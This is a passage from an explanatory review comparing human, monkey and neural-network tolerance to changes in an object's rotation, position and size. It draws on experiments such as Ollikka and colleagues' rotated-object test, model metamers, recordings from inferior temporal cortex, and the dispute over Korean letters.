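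The task was to choose between two labels for each image. If EfficientNet had classified the image correctly, the wrong label was usually the one it ranked second. Otherwise, it was the label EfficientNet had assigned. For the three images of a cannon, for example, the wrong labels were rifle, hourglass and guillotine.

Twelve of the 24 observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and the other twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A mask of flickering coloured noise followed, and then the two labels appeared. Each observer saw each object in only one pose, so seeing it upright could not help them recognise it when rotated. The observers then repeated the task with no mask or time limit and with the labels visible from the start. They took 2 seconds per image on average.

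Ollikka and colleagues gave the same task to five vision networks and seven vision-language models. Two of the vision networks were convolutional (ConvNeXt-XL and a RegNetY trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images) and three were transformers. Each vision network's answer was whichever of the two labels had the higher output. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
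|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The five networks' accuracy fell by over 30 percentage points on average, and even the best network, the RegNetY, scored 70.1% on rotated objects.

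Guessing scores 50%, so these percentages understate the gap. If a viewer recognises a share k of the objects and guesses the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this estimate, people recognised 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 ms and 40% at 40 ms, compared with 34% for the networks. The estimate is rough, especially for the networks, because the wrong labels came from another network's output and the networks may have picked them more often than they would random labels.

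Kheradpisheh and colleagues expected that the people in their experiments would have done better with more time, and the results also support this. With only 40 ms, people performed at about the level of the networks, so brief exposures can hide most of the advantage people have in ordinary viewing.

### How the choice of images and labels affects the gap

EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, which could put other networks at a disadvantage. The five networks scored 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on both, so the networks trailed them by about 20 points even on the images that EfficientNet got right.

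The selection makes the gap larger than it would be for random poses. Ollikka and colleagues say that EfficientNet fails on about 15% of random poses. Weighting the two results accordingly gives an accuracy of about 76% for the networks (0.85 × 80.0 + 0.15 × 54.2), compared with about 99% for people.

The objects were computer models without a background, whereas the networks had trained on photographs. But the same five networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects within 10° of upright, so the artificial images were not the main problem. Leaving out the background also removed clues to the object's identity, so the test measures recognition of the object itself and doesn't show how large the gap would be in real scenes.

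The answer options may have helped people more than networks. A person who can't identify a rotated canoe may still see that it isn't a toaster, which was the wrong option for one of the canoe images. Ollikka and colleagues point out that people can reconsider an image once they know the options, while the five vision networks can't. Having to name each object without options would probably lower people's scores, but it would also make the task harder for the networks.

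### Error consistency

Two viewers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. Ollikka and colleagues measure this with error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa. Let c_obs be the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most that is possible:

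κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 1 means the viewers fail on the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. For example, two viewers who are each right on 70% of images should agree on 58% by chance (both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%). If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.21/0.42 = 0.5.

For the rotated images, Ollikka and colleagues found that the five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people who saw each image for 40 ms. They conclude that feedforward networks are not good models of human vision, even when viewing time is short.

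Guessing weakens this evidence because it lowers κ even between viewers who recognise the same objects. Suppose two people recognise the same 40% of images and guess the rest, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Each is right 70% of the time, and they agree 70% of the time, so κ is only 0.12/0.42 ≈ 0.29. A network always gives the same answer to the same image, so comparisons between networks don't have this problem. Ollikka and colleagues found that people's errors were less predictable than those of networks, as we would expect if people were guessing.

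Networks and people also differ in average accuracy, which is less affected by individual guesses. The networks scored 26 points lower on the images that EfficientNet had misclassified than on the others, whereas people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, with or without a time limit. EfficientNet's mistakes are therefore a good predictor of other networks' errors but not of people's.

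Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. All five networks chose "matchstick" for a rotated stretcher, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people chose correctly even when they saw the image for only 40 ms. For a jellyfish, the networks were right and most people chose "lampshade", which has a similar outline. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few examples, and the researchers acknowledge that testing it would require changing the objects' texture separately from their shape.

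*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether newer vision-language models can combine local cues in upright images into a whole. On the same 60 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 18% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%, while two people scored 67%. This fits the idea that models make less use of overall structure than people do, but the questions don't test rotation, and the best model did better than people on one of the 12 types of task.

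### Why people need more time

Extra viewing time helped most with rotated objects. Increasing it from 40 to 150 ms raised accuracy by 18.6 points for rotated objects and 7.8 for upright ones. Removing the time limit added another 10.5 points for rotated objects and nothing for upright ones. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several processes that could need this extra time, and these processes lead to different predictions.

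The brain may simply be accumulating evidence. Coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times, and signals from the eye are noisy, so a longer look provides more complete and reliable information. If this is the main reason extra time helps, it should help in much the same way with any image that is hard to make out, such as a faint picture of an upright object. Accuracy should also rise gradually, with no sudden improvement when a new process begins.

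Another possibility is recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Earlier research suggests that this feedback starts after about 80 ms. If this is right, the mask causes much of the difficulty at 40 ms, and people should do much better if a blank screen follows the image instead. Adding similar feedback to a network should also help it recognise rotated objects. Ollikka and colleagues knew of no study that had tried this.

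A third explanation is that the visual system interacts with other brain areas, including those that control eye movements. People may look at one part of an object after another and combine what they see. These interactions probably begin at least 150 ms after the first glance, so they can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms. They could explain the later improvement. If they do, people who have to keep their eyes still should gain much less from unlimited time.

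The experiment can't separate these explanations, which may all be partly right. For example, the brain could use recurrent circuits to accumulate evidence. The condition with unlimited time also differed in having no mask, showing the labels from the start and using images the observers had already seen. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing made little difference because the task was so easy without a time limit.

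People might also imagine rotating the object until it is upright, a process that *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) models with a neural network. If so, recognition should take longer at larger angles, as naming did in classic studies of rotated drawings. Ollikka and colleagues did not test this systematically, because each observer could see each object in only one pose.

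### Vision-language models

The results for Gemini 1.5 show that the gap isn't inherent to artificial networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, about one point below people with unlimited time. Other vision-language models of the same generation did much worse, and Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing.

One explanation from Ollikka and colleagues is that vision-language models process the image and the two labels together, so they can check how well each label fits. This can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP scored 84.0%, about the same as GPT-4o, even though it converts images and labels into features separately and picks the label whose features match best. Claude 3 Opus processed the image and labels together but did not benefit from it.

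Training data is another possible explanation, since Gemini may have been trained on more images or more rotated objects. It may even have seen the test objects, because the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about the training data to settle this. Rewording the question also had a small effect. On the images that EfficientNet had misclassified, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

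No published study seems to have repeated this test with models from 2026. The best model had almost matched people by 2024, so the original result no longer supports a general claim that people recognise rotated objects better than AI does. Newer models may not all have closed the gap, though, because models released at about the same time differed by more than 50 points.

### Judging how far an object has turned

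Newer tests show that vision-language models are poor at judging rotation, which is a different ability from recognising a rotated object. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed models two photographs of a product on a turntable. The table gives the percentage accuracy of GPT-5.4, the newest of the 12 models tested.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
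| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 100 | 50 |
| Is the turn below, equal to or above 90°? | 40.3 | 93.3 | 33.3 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1 | 88.9 | 33.3 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 34.6 | 56.5 | 11.1 |

A model could fail at the last three questions and recognise every object. A perfectly invariant feature carries no information about the angle, so invariance could even make these questions harder. But the models' features did contain some information about the angle. A linear readout trained on the features of three open models judged the rough size of the turn better than the models did in their own answers.

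Models also have trouble telling which way up a picture is. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RotBench* with photographs turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. GPT-5 was right on every upright photograph and on 81% of upside-down ones, but on only 41% of those turned by 90° and 59% of those turned by 270°. People scored at least 97% at every angle, partly because the researchers had discarded photographs that at least two of the three human evaluators got wrong.

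Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on short strings of characters that turn into other characters when upside down, as 6 turns into 9. Most of the models could read both the original and the turned picture, with accuracies of about 90% or more. But when they saw only the original and had to predict what it would become, the best model was right 6.14% of the time. This suggests that these models don't recognise turned pictures by imagining them the right way up, as people may sometimes do. The task doesn't test invariance, though, because the correct answer changes when the picture turns.

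### Networks trained on several views

Training on several views of the same scene can also enable a network to match people at perceiving 3D shape. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested a transformer called VGGT, which had been trained without object labels to predict depth and camera position from sets of images taken at different places in a scene.

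In their task, the viewer sees two images of one object from different viewpoints and a third image of another object, and has to pick the odd one out. VGGT estimates how reliable its depth predictions are, and this estimate should be higher when two images show the same object, so the researchers took the image with the lowest estimates as VGGT's answer. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, which was not a significant difference. DINOv2, which supplies the first stage of VGGT but was trained on separate photographs, scored 28.5.

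The trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. When Bonnen and colleagues grouped the trials by VGGT's confidence, human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. People also took longer on trials for which VGGT needed more of its 24 layers to reach a stable answer. VGGT processes each set of images in one forward pass, so the extra layers may do some of the processing for which people need extra time.

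This is good evidence that single-pass networks can handle rotation in depth as well as people do, but the task was to match shapes, not name objects. VGGT also processed pairs of images together, whereas DINOv2 processed each image separately, so the testing method may explain some of the difference between them. Bonnen and colleagues warn that the match in timing may only mean that some trials are harder for any system, since VGGT has no eye movements and may solve the task differently.

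### Model metamers

Rotation tests look for changes that people can ignore and networks can't. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that looks different from a photograph but produces almost the same responses at a chosen layer of a network. Let m(x) be that layer's responses to a photograph x. The researchers started with random noise x′ and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce the distance

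‖m(x′) − m(x)‖.

When the distance is close to zero, all later layers also respond almost identically to both images, so the network gives them the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also be able to recognise the metamer.

People assigned metamers from ten standard object-recognition networks to one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the photographs. Their accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Other networks usually failed to recognise these late metamers too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores certain differences that neither people nor other networks ignore.

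Training networks to rely more on shape than on texture did not make the metamers easier to recognise. This suggests that the difference between structure and detail, which might explain the errors on rotated objects, does not explain why metamers are unrecognisable. Reducing aliasing in AlexNet made metamers from intermediate layers considerably easier to recognise, but hardly helped with those from the final layers.

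Metamers are strong evidence that networks and people have different invariances overall, but they provide little evidence about geometric transformations. If a network were perfectly invariant to shifts, a shifted photograph would be one of its metamers, and people would recognise it easily. Metamers made from noise come from elsewhere in the enormous set of images that produce the same response in a network. A network could therefore have the same order of difficulty as people for shifts, rotations and changes of size, and still have metamers that people can't recognise. The aliasing result is the most relevant to geometry because it suggests that a change that makes networks more stable under shifts also makes their intermediate features more like those of people.

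People might have their own metamers that no network would recognise, but nobody can currently create them because doing so requires access to every response in the brain. Feather and colleagues think this possibility is unlikely to explain the results, since changes to training and architecture made the networks' metamers much more recognisable to people.

### Predicting IT responses to unfamiliar images

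One of the main arguments that networks resemble primate vision is that their features are similar to responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how well 26 networks predicted IT responses and how well people recognised the networks' metamers. A network can therefore predict brain activity fairly well without sharing people's invariances.

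The predictions also get worse for unfamiliar kinds of image. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) present MacaqueITBench, a set of recordings, mostly from IT, made while seven monkeys viewed 8,233 images. They fitted a linear map from a network's features to the responses of each neuron, leaving out one kind of image, such as the quarter with the highest contrast. They then measured how well the map predicted responses to the missing images. Across eight networks and five image properties, the predictions retained between 20% and 66% of their usual accuracy.

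All five properties concerned colour, brightness or contrast, so the results don't show what would happen with shifted, rotated or resized objects. The fault may also lie in the linear map rather than the network's features, because the map was fitted to a limited set of images. The results are still a reason for caution about the match that Ratan Murty and Arun found between VGG-16 and IT, because that match may be weaker for other kinds of image.

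## How invariant human and monkey vision is

People and monkeys tolerate changes in an object's position and size well, though not perfectly. Rotation often slows recognition or causes errors. This pattern is the standard for judging whether networks resemble primate vision, but the exact amount of invariance measured depends on the experiment. Adults have already seen most objects in many places, sizes and poses, so tests with familiar objects can't separate trained invariance from online invariance. Vision is also sharp only near the centre of gaze, so moving an object away from the centre also makes it harder to see.

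### Familiar objects in new positions

Some of the strongest evidence that people ignore position when recognising objects comes from priming, in which seeing something once makes it easier to recognise later. In 1991, Irving Biederman and Eric Cooper briefly showed people a picture of an object in one part of the visual field and tested several minutes later how well they named it. In their 2009 retrospective, *Translational and reflectional priming invariance*, they report that people named the object faster and more accurately the second time, and that moving or mirroring the picture did not reduce the benefit. Seeing a differently shaped object with the same name helped less, so part of the benefit came from the shape.

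Fiser and Biederman (2001), in *Invariance of long-term visual priming to scale, reflection, translation, and hemisphere*, used a larger shift. They showed each picture for 185 milliseconds, 5° to the left or right of where the person was looking. A picture that reappeared on the other side had moved by 10°, but people benefited as much from having seen it before as when it reappeared in the same place. Each picture contained only coarse or only fine detail, and switching from one to the other made no difference either. Fiser and Biederman conclude that priming depends on an object's parts and their arrangement, not on the exact position of its edges.

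These experiments can't show online invariance, because most people have seen chairs in every part of their visual field. They may match a new picture of a chair to a representation that years of experience have already made tolerant of changes in position.

Biederman and Cooper found that participants could recall a picture's position, size and orientation, although none of these affected priming. They infer that one glance produces two representations, only one of which includes these properties. If so, a neuron whose response changes with position may contribute to that representation, and its sensitivity to position would be weak evidence of how well the animal recognises objects.

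### Limits with unfamiliar patterns

Experiments with unfamiliar patterns often found much less tolerance. In 1990, Tatjana Nazir and Kevin O'Regan taught people to recognise dot patterns in one part of the visual field and found that recognition was worse elsewhere. *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2020) reviews several later results of this kind. Marcus Dill and Manfred Fahle found that people were less accurate at judging whether two patterns were the same when the second appeared just 2° away from the first. In a 2008 experiment by David Cox and James DiCarlo, a monkey that had learned four new objects in one place could only guess when they appeared 4° away.

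Much of the loss may be because the patterns in these experiments often differed only in fine detail. To tell such patterns apart, people may have to rely on early visual areas, where each cell covers only a small part of the visual field. Consistent with this, Dill and Edelman (1997), in *Translation Invariance in Object Recognition and its Relation to other Visual Transformations*, found complete translation invariance when people compared computer-generated animals, however similar the animals were.

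Recognition of complex images can still depend on where they appear. In *Position Specificity of Learning Using Complex Visual Stimuli*, people practised identifying one of five faces or textures above or below where they were looking. Accuracy fell when the images moved to the other position, but it stayed above its level before practice. *Position-Specific Learning* reports a similar partial transfer with textures that varied at random, so people could not have memorised details of a few images.

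Position invariance also seems to depend on what people have to learn. *Category learning induces position invariance of recognition* compares learning to tell patterns apart, which transfers poorly to new positions, with learning to sort them into categories. It proposes that category learning leads people to store the relations between a pattern's parts, which stay the same wherever the pattern appears.

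### New objects learned in one place

A fair test of online invariance needs new objects that look like real ones and differ in their overall structure. Bowers, Vankov and Ludwig ran such a test in 2016. Ten people learned names for six abstract figures that always appeared 5.5° to one side of where they were looking. They then named the figures correctly 92% of the time in that position, 81% at the centre of gaze and 71% at 5.5° on the other side. Guessing would score 17%. Poor acuity can't explain the drop at the centre, because people see best there.

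In a second experiment, the figure stayed in the middle of the screen while the point people had to look at changed. Accuracy fell from 91% to 77% when this moved the figure's image 13° across the retina. Because the figure had not moved on the screen, its new position on the retina must have caused the drop.

Blything and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, then used more realistic objects and larger shifts. They paired 24 computer-generated 3D objects so that each pair had similar parts in different arrangements, and assigned one object from each pair to category A and the other to B. An eye tracker followed people's gaze, and a mask replaced the object if they looked more than 1.5° from the centre. Before the test began, people had to name the category of every object, usually all 24, without a mistake.

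Each of the seven experiments tested ten people. Test images appeared for 100 milliseconds in every row of the table except the top one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In rows where people had learned the objects at the side, the third column gives their accuracy at the side instead of at the centre.

| Where people learned the objects | New test position | Accuracy, trained position (%) | Accuracy, new position (%) |
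|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9° to the side, no time limit | 98 | 94 |
| Centre | 9° to the side | 97 | 82 |
| Centre and 9° to one side | 9° to the other side | 93 | 85 |
| All at the centre, then half of them at 9° on each side | 9° on the side where the object had not appeared | 83 | 81 |
| Half of them at 9° on each side, none at the centre | 9° on the other side, a shift of 18° | 97 | 89 |

In the top two rows, the effect of the shift is mixed with that of poorer acuity away from the centre of gaze. The other three rows don't have this problem, because both test positions were equally far from the centre. Accuracy still fell by 8 points in two of these experiments. The drop is larger after correcting for guessing, because scores of 97% and 89% mean that people recognised about 94% and 78% of the objects.

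The experiment in the fourth row found no clear difference between the positions, but weaker learning may have hidden an advantage for the trained position. People had to get only 12 consecutive objects right at each side, instead of 24, and their accuracy in the trained position was 10 points lower than in the experiment in the third row.

Blything and colleagues conclude that people are extremely tolerant of shifts but not completely invariant to them. One objection is that the objects may have reminded people of familiar things. Twenty other people rated this resemblance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.91. More familiar-looking objects were somewhat easier overall, but for shifts of 18° the correlation was weak and not significant, and accuracy was close to 90% even for the five least familiar objects. The results may also be slightly optimistic because 17 further people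 failed to learn the objects within 90 minutes and did not take the test.

### The dispute over Korean letters

Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, found less invariance to position. They showed a Korean letter to people who couldn't read Korean for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement. Two seconds later they showed either the same letter or a similar one, again for 33 milliseconds, and asked whether the two were the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

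When the first letter appeared at the centre of gaze, accuracy stayed high for letters 2° tall even when the second was shifted by up to 7°, but for letters 0.5° tall it dropped significantly after a shift of 1°. Han and colleagues describe this as a window of invariance that widens with letter size. People did worse when the first letter appeared away from the centre, especially if the second appeared at the centre.

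Han and colleagues considered whether people could not see the shifted letters well enough to recognize them. They tested three Koreans, who already knew the letters and scored above 85% even at the furthest positions used for the other participants. Since the letters were visible at those positions, the researchers concluded that the window of invariance is narrower than the window of visibility.

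In a reply, Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*, object that the baseline was wrong. Han and colleagues compared shifted letters with pairs in which both letters appeared at the centre, where vision is sharpest. To isolate the effect of position, one has to hold acuity constant, for example by comparing these two conditions:

- Both letters appear 7° to the left.
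- One letter appears 7° to the left and the other 7° to the right.

Han and colleagues had collected these data but reported them only in a supplement. Accuracy was similar in the two conditions for every letter size, so moving a large letter by as much as 14° made little difference. The reply also rejects the argument from the Korean participants, because readers of Korean have years of practice at recognising blurred letters away from the centre of gaze. A letter they can identify may be too indistinct for someone who has never seen it.

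The comparison at equal distances is the better test of position tolerance, and it removes most of the evidence for a narrow window. It is weaker for the smallest letters because accuracy for them was already low away from the centre in both conditions, so a shift could lower it less. People also had to remember a letter for only two seconds. In Blything and colleagues' own experiments, people had to learn objects, and they did lose some accuracy at equal distances.

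The window that Han and colleagues measured matters in practice, because someone who glances at a small unfamiliar letter may fail to recognise it a few degrees away, but its cause is disputed. If the limit comes mainly from lower acuity away from the centre of gaze, people compensate by looking directly at an object, and a model of human vision needs a blurred periphery more than weaker tolerance of shifts.

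Neither group fully explains why it was harder to recognise a letter at the centre after seeing it at the side than the reverse. Blything and colleagues suggest that a blurred image of an unfamiliar letter is difficult to keep in memory for two seconds. Han and colleagues suggest that a letter seen at the centre leaves both fine and coarse versions in memory, while one seen at the side leaves only a coarse version. Varying the delay between the letters could help decide between these explanations, since the difference should grow with the delay if the blurred image is hard to keep in memory.

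### Changes of size

Han and colleagues tested changes of size with both letters at the centre of gaze, so the objection about acuity doesn't apply. They compared letters half a degree tall with letters of 2° and 5°, up to a tenfold change. Accuracy was above 83% in every condition, and changing the size made no significant difference, even though people had seen each new shape only once, for a thirtieth of a second.

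The test had only ten participants, so it could have missed a small loss. It also used black letters on a plain white background, whereas Kheradpisheh and colleagues, who found changes in size harder to handle, placed their objects on photographs.

Han and colleagues explain the tolerance with a network that takes ten crops, all centred on the point of gaze. Each crop is 1.5 times as wide as the one before, so the widest is about 38 times as wide as the narrowest, and the network samples the wider crops more coarsely. It applies the same filters to every crop and takes the maximum across crops, much as Perzanowski and Lindeberg's network does with its scale channels. Because only the narrow crops contain fine detail, the network fails to recognise small letters away from the centre, as people do.

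Han and colleagues trained this network and an ordinary convolutional one on handwritten digits of many sizes, then tested both on Korean letters. When the size changed, the ordinary network did better than guessing but significantly worse than people. The researchers take this as evidence that scale invariance is built into human vision from birth or from early in development.

Built-in scale channels could explain human performance, but so could varied experience. The ordinary network had seen ten kinds of digit, whereas the participants had spent their lives watching objects approach and recede. Biscione and Bowers later found that ordinary networks trained on resized 3D objects became tolerant of changes in size for new classes.

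### Rotation in the plane

Rotating an everyday object in the plane usually affects how quickly people recognise it more than whether they recognise it. In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur timed people as they named line drawings of familiar objects at different angles. Naming took longer as the drawings turned further from upright, up to about 120°. The effect shrank when people named the same drawings again, so some of their tolerance to rotation came from practice.

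Faces are an exception to this good accuracy. Robert Yin showed in 1969 that turning pictures upside down impaired memory for faces much more than memory for other things that people usually see upright, such as houses. A common explanation is that people recognise faces by the exact spacing of their features, which they have learned to judge almost only in upright faces. Human tolerance of rotation therefore depends on the kind of object and on what people must distinguish. For example, people can easily tell an upside-down face from an upside-down house, but find it harder to tell two upside-down faces apart.

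Knowlton, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *Visual Priming of Inverted and Rotated Objects*, measured how long an object had to be visible in a rapid series of images for people to identify it. Rotation clearly made objects harder to identify. Earlier exposure to an object reduced the time needed, an effect called priming, but the reduction was about as large when the earlier picture had a different orientation.

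The two findings are compatible if people match a turned object to the same stored representation as an upright one but take longer to do so. Seeing the object in either orientation would then strengthen that representation. Human vision would therefore appear sensitive to rotation when measured by naming time alone and almost invariant when measured by priming alone.

Most tests of networks record whether the final label is right, so they correspond to neither. By that measure, people with unlimited time were almost perfect in Ollikka and colleagues' test of rotated objects.

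### Rotation in depth

Researchers have disagreed about rotation in depth since the 1980s, because the leading theories predict different amounts of invariance. In Biederman's theory, people describe an object by its parts and their arrangement. The parts are simple volumes, such as bricks, cones and cylinders, which he called geons. A mug and a bucket, for example, each consist of a cylinder and a curved tube, but the tube is attached to the side of the mug and the top of the bucket.

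People can identify these parts from properties of their outlines that rarely change with viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel. The theory therefore predicts almost complete invariance as long as the same parts stay visible, and failures when a part disappears from view or when two objects have the same parts in the same arrangement.

Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff argued instead that people store several views of each object and compare a new view with them. If so, recognition should become slower and less accurate as the new view moves away from the stored ones. Recognition of an object often seen from many sides would appear invariant only because any new view is close to a stored one.

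In 1992, Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman tested how well people recognise objects from new viewpoints, using shapes like bent wires. People learned each shape from two groups of viewpoints and then had to recognise it from others. They did best with viewpoints between the two groups, worse with viewpoints beyond them, and worst when the shape turned about a different axis.

This pattern also suggests that people would combine evidence from several stored views, rather than compare a new view only with the nearest one. If the stored views were at 0° and 80°, new views at 40° and 120° would both be 40° from the nearest stored view. Comparing each with only that view would make them equally difficult, but people do better with views that lie between the stored ones.

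The two sides reached different results mainly because they used different objects. Bent wires all have the same kind of parts, so a description in terms of parts can hardly distinguish them. Everyday objects usually have different parts, and Biederman and Cooper report that priming for such objects survives rotation in depth as long as people can still make out the original structure. The theories may therefore apply to different tasks, where parts are enough to tell a mug from a lamp but telling one bent wire from another requires stored views.

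Kheradpisheh and colleagues point out that the early experiments on both sides used simple shapes. Their own test used more realistic objects but did not compare familiar views with unfamiliar ones, so it also can't show whether recognition relies on parts or stored views.

### Tolerance in IT neurons

Cells in inferior temporal cortex (IT) differ greatly in how well they tolerate changes in size. Minami Ito and colleagues found in 1995 that about a fifth of the IT cells they tested responded over a size range of more than 16 to 1, while more than two fifths responded over a range of less than 4 to 1.

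The responses of a group of cells can be more reliable than those of single cells. In 2005, Chou Hung and colleagues trained a linear readout on the responses of about 100 IT recording sites to objects at one size and position. The readout could then recognise the objects at sizes and positions it had not been trained on. The same held for objects that the monkeys had not seen before, which suggests that IT supports online as well as trained tolerance.

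Tolerance of rotation in depth is narrower. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to recognise bent-wire shapes and found neurons in IT that responded most strongly to one view and less as the shape turned away from it. These neurons had an average range of about 42°, which Riesenhuber and Poggio tried to reproduce in HMAX. Their responses fit the theory of stored views, although the monkeys had learned objects that favour it. Other laboratories have found IT cells that respond to a face or a familiar object from almost any side.

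The clearest evidence that IT neurons are sensitive to position comes from a 2003 study by DiCarlo and John Maunsell, who recorded from 146 of these neurons while monkeys identified small shapes, 0.6° wide, at positions up to 1.5° from the centre of gaze. The monkeys recognised the shapes about equally well at every position, but the response of a typical neuron fell by about 60% between its best and worst positions. About half of the neurons did not respond at all to shapes in at least one position.

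These neurons still mostly preferred the same shapes in every position, which is the kind of stable preference that Ratan Murty and Arun measured. This can explain how the monkeys were accurate even though their neurons were far from invariant.

DiCarlo and Maunsell could not say why their neurons were so much more sensitive to position than those in earlier work, where receptive fields were up to 26° wide. They suggested that this might be due to the small size of the shapes or the monkeys' long training at fixed positions. Cox and DiCarlo's monkey, which could not recognise new objects after a shift of 4°, had also been trained at length, seeing each object more than 20,000 times. Such training might teach an animal to rely on cues that work at one position, much as Biscione and Bowers' networks lost tolerance when training continued at the left edge of the canvas.

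Tolerance also depends on how selective a neuron is. Davide Zoccolan and colleagues reported in 2007 that IT neurons that responded to only a few objects tended to tolerate less change in position, size and background than neurons that responded to many. A changed image is more likely to stop matching a neuron's preferred features if the neuron is tuned to a precise combination of them. Two studies can therefore find different average tolerances just because they tested different neurons or objects.

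### How experience changes tolerance

Within hours, experience can weaken adults' tolerance to changes in an object's position. Cox and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having participants look towards an object that appeared to one side. While the participants' eyes were moving, when people notice very little, a computer replaced the object with a different one. Most participants did not notice the change.

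Normally, the images just before and just after an eye movement show the same object in two positions. If the visual system learns by linking images that follow closely in time, swapping one object for another during the eye movement should teach it to link the two objects. After about an hour of these swaps, people became more likely to confuse the two objects across the two positions, but not objects that had stayed the same during eye movements.

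Nuo Li and DiCarlo found a matching change in single IT neurons in 2008. They chose neurons that responded more strongly to one object than to another, wherever the objects appeared. Monkeys then repeatedly looked towards the objects while a computer swapped them at one position, 3° above or below the centre of gaze, but left them unchanged at a control position on the other side. Within an hour or two, the difference in response shrank at the swapped position and sometimes began to reverse, but it did not shrink at the control position. The monkeys received no reward for treating the two objects as the same, so the change needed no labels.

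These results show that experience can alter tolerance, but they don't prove that experience created it, because a built-in mechanism could also be adjustable. Participants in Blything and colleagues' experiments recognised new objects after shifts of 18° without having seen them in the new positions, so people don't have to see each object in every position. One account that fits both findings is that people learn general features that tolerate shifts from a lifetime of eye movements and use them to recognise new objects, while unusual experience with a particular pair of objects can still disturb this tolerance.

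### What a comparison with networks has to match

Adults have years of visual experience before an experiment, so a fair comparison requires a network that has also been trained on images beforehand. Blything and colleagues tested such a network, VGG-16, by training it on the same 24 objects that people had learned. They then shifted the objects, which were 40 pixels wide, by up to 160 pixels. That is four times the objects' width, compared with a maximum of 3.6 times in the test with people.

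As in Biscione and Bowers's tests, the ordinary network needed pretraining to recognise objects in new positions. The pretrained network's accuracy fell from about 100% to about 85% at the largest shifts, close to the human results. A version with global average pooling lost no accuracy.

The perfectly invariant version is therefore a less accurate model of people, although it is the better classifier for this task. A network can differ from human vision by being too tolerant as well as too sensitive. The pretrained network's fit is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because part of the human decline came from lower acuity away from the centre of gaze, and an ordinary network processes the whole image at the same resolution.

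In their reply to Han and colleagues, Blything and colleagues added noise that increased towards the edges of the images, to mimic the degradation of peripheral vision. They pretrained VGG-16 on digits in many places and sizes, then trained it to classify Korean letters shown in one place. Its accuracy was nearly the same at the trained position and at the matching position on the other side, but fell for small letters far from the centre. With this noise, an ordinary network can therefore reproduce the main pattern in Han and colleagues' data without built-in scale channels, though it did not reproduce the difference between moving towards the centre and moving away from it.

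A fair comparison also requires models and people to have the same amount of experience with the new object. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* reports signs that its models learned more slowly than people from a few random views of new objects. The study then showed people a single image of each of two objects and tested them with shifts, changes of size and both kinds of rotation. This measures how well people generalize from one view to others, which is closer to what they do in daily life than training a readout on hundreds of transformed images.

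People and networks can also have similar accuracy but different representations. According to *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks*, tolerance of transformations increases from lower to higher visual areas in people but decreases from lower to higher layers in 14 networks. Tolerance here means that the relations among objects' representations stay the same when the objects are transformed. For example, if a cat's representation is closer to a dog's than to a car's when all three are large, it should also be closer when they are small. A network can give the right label at both sizes without preserving these relations, because it is trained only to give the right label.

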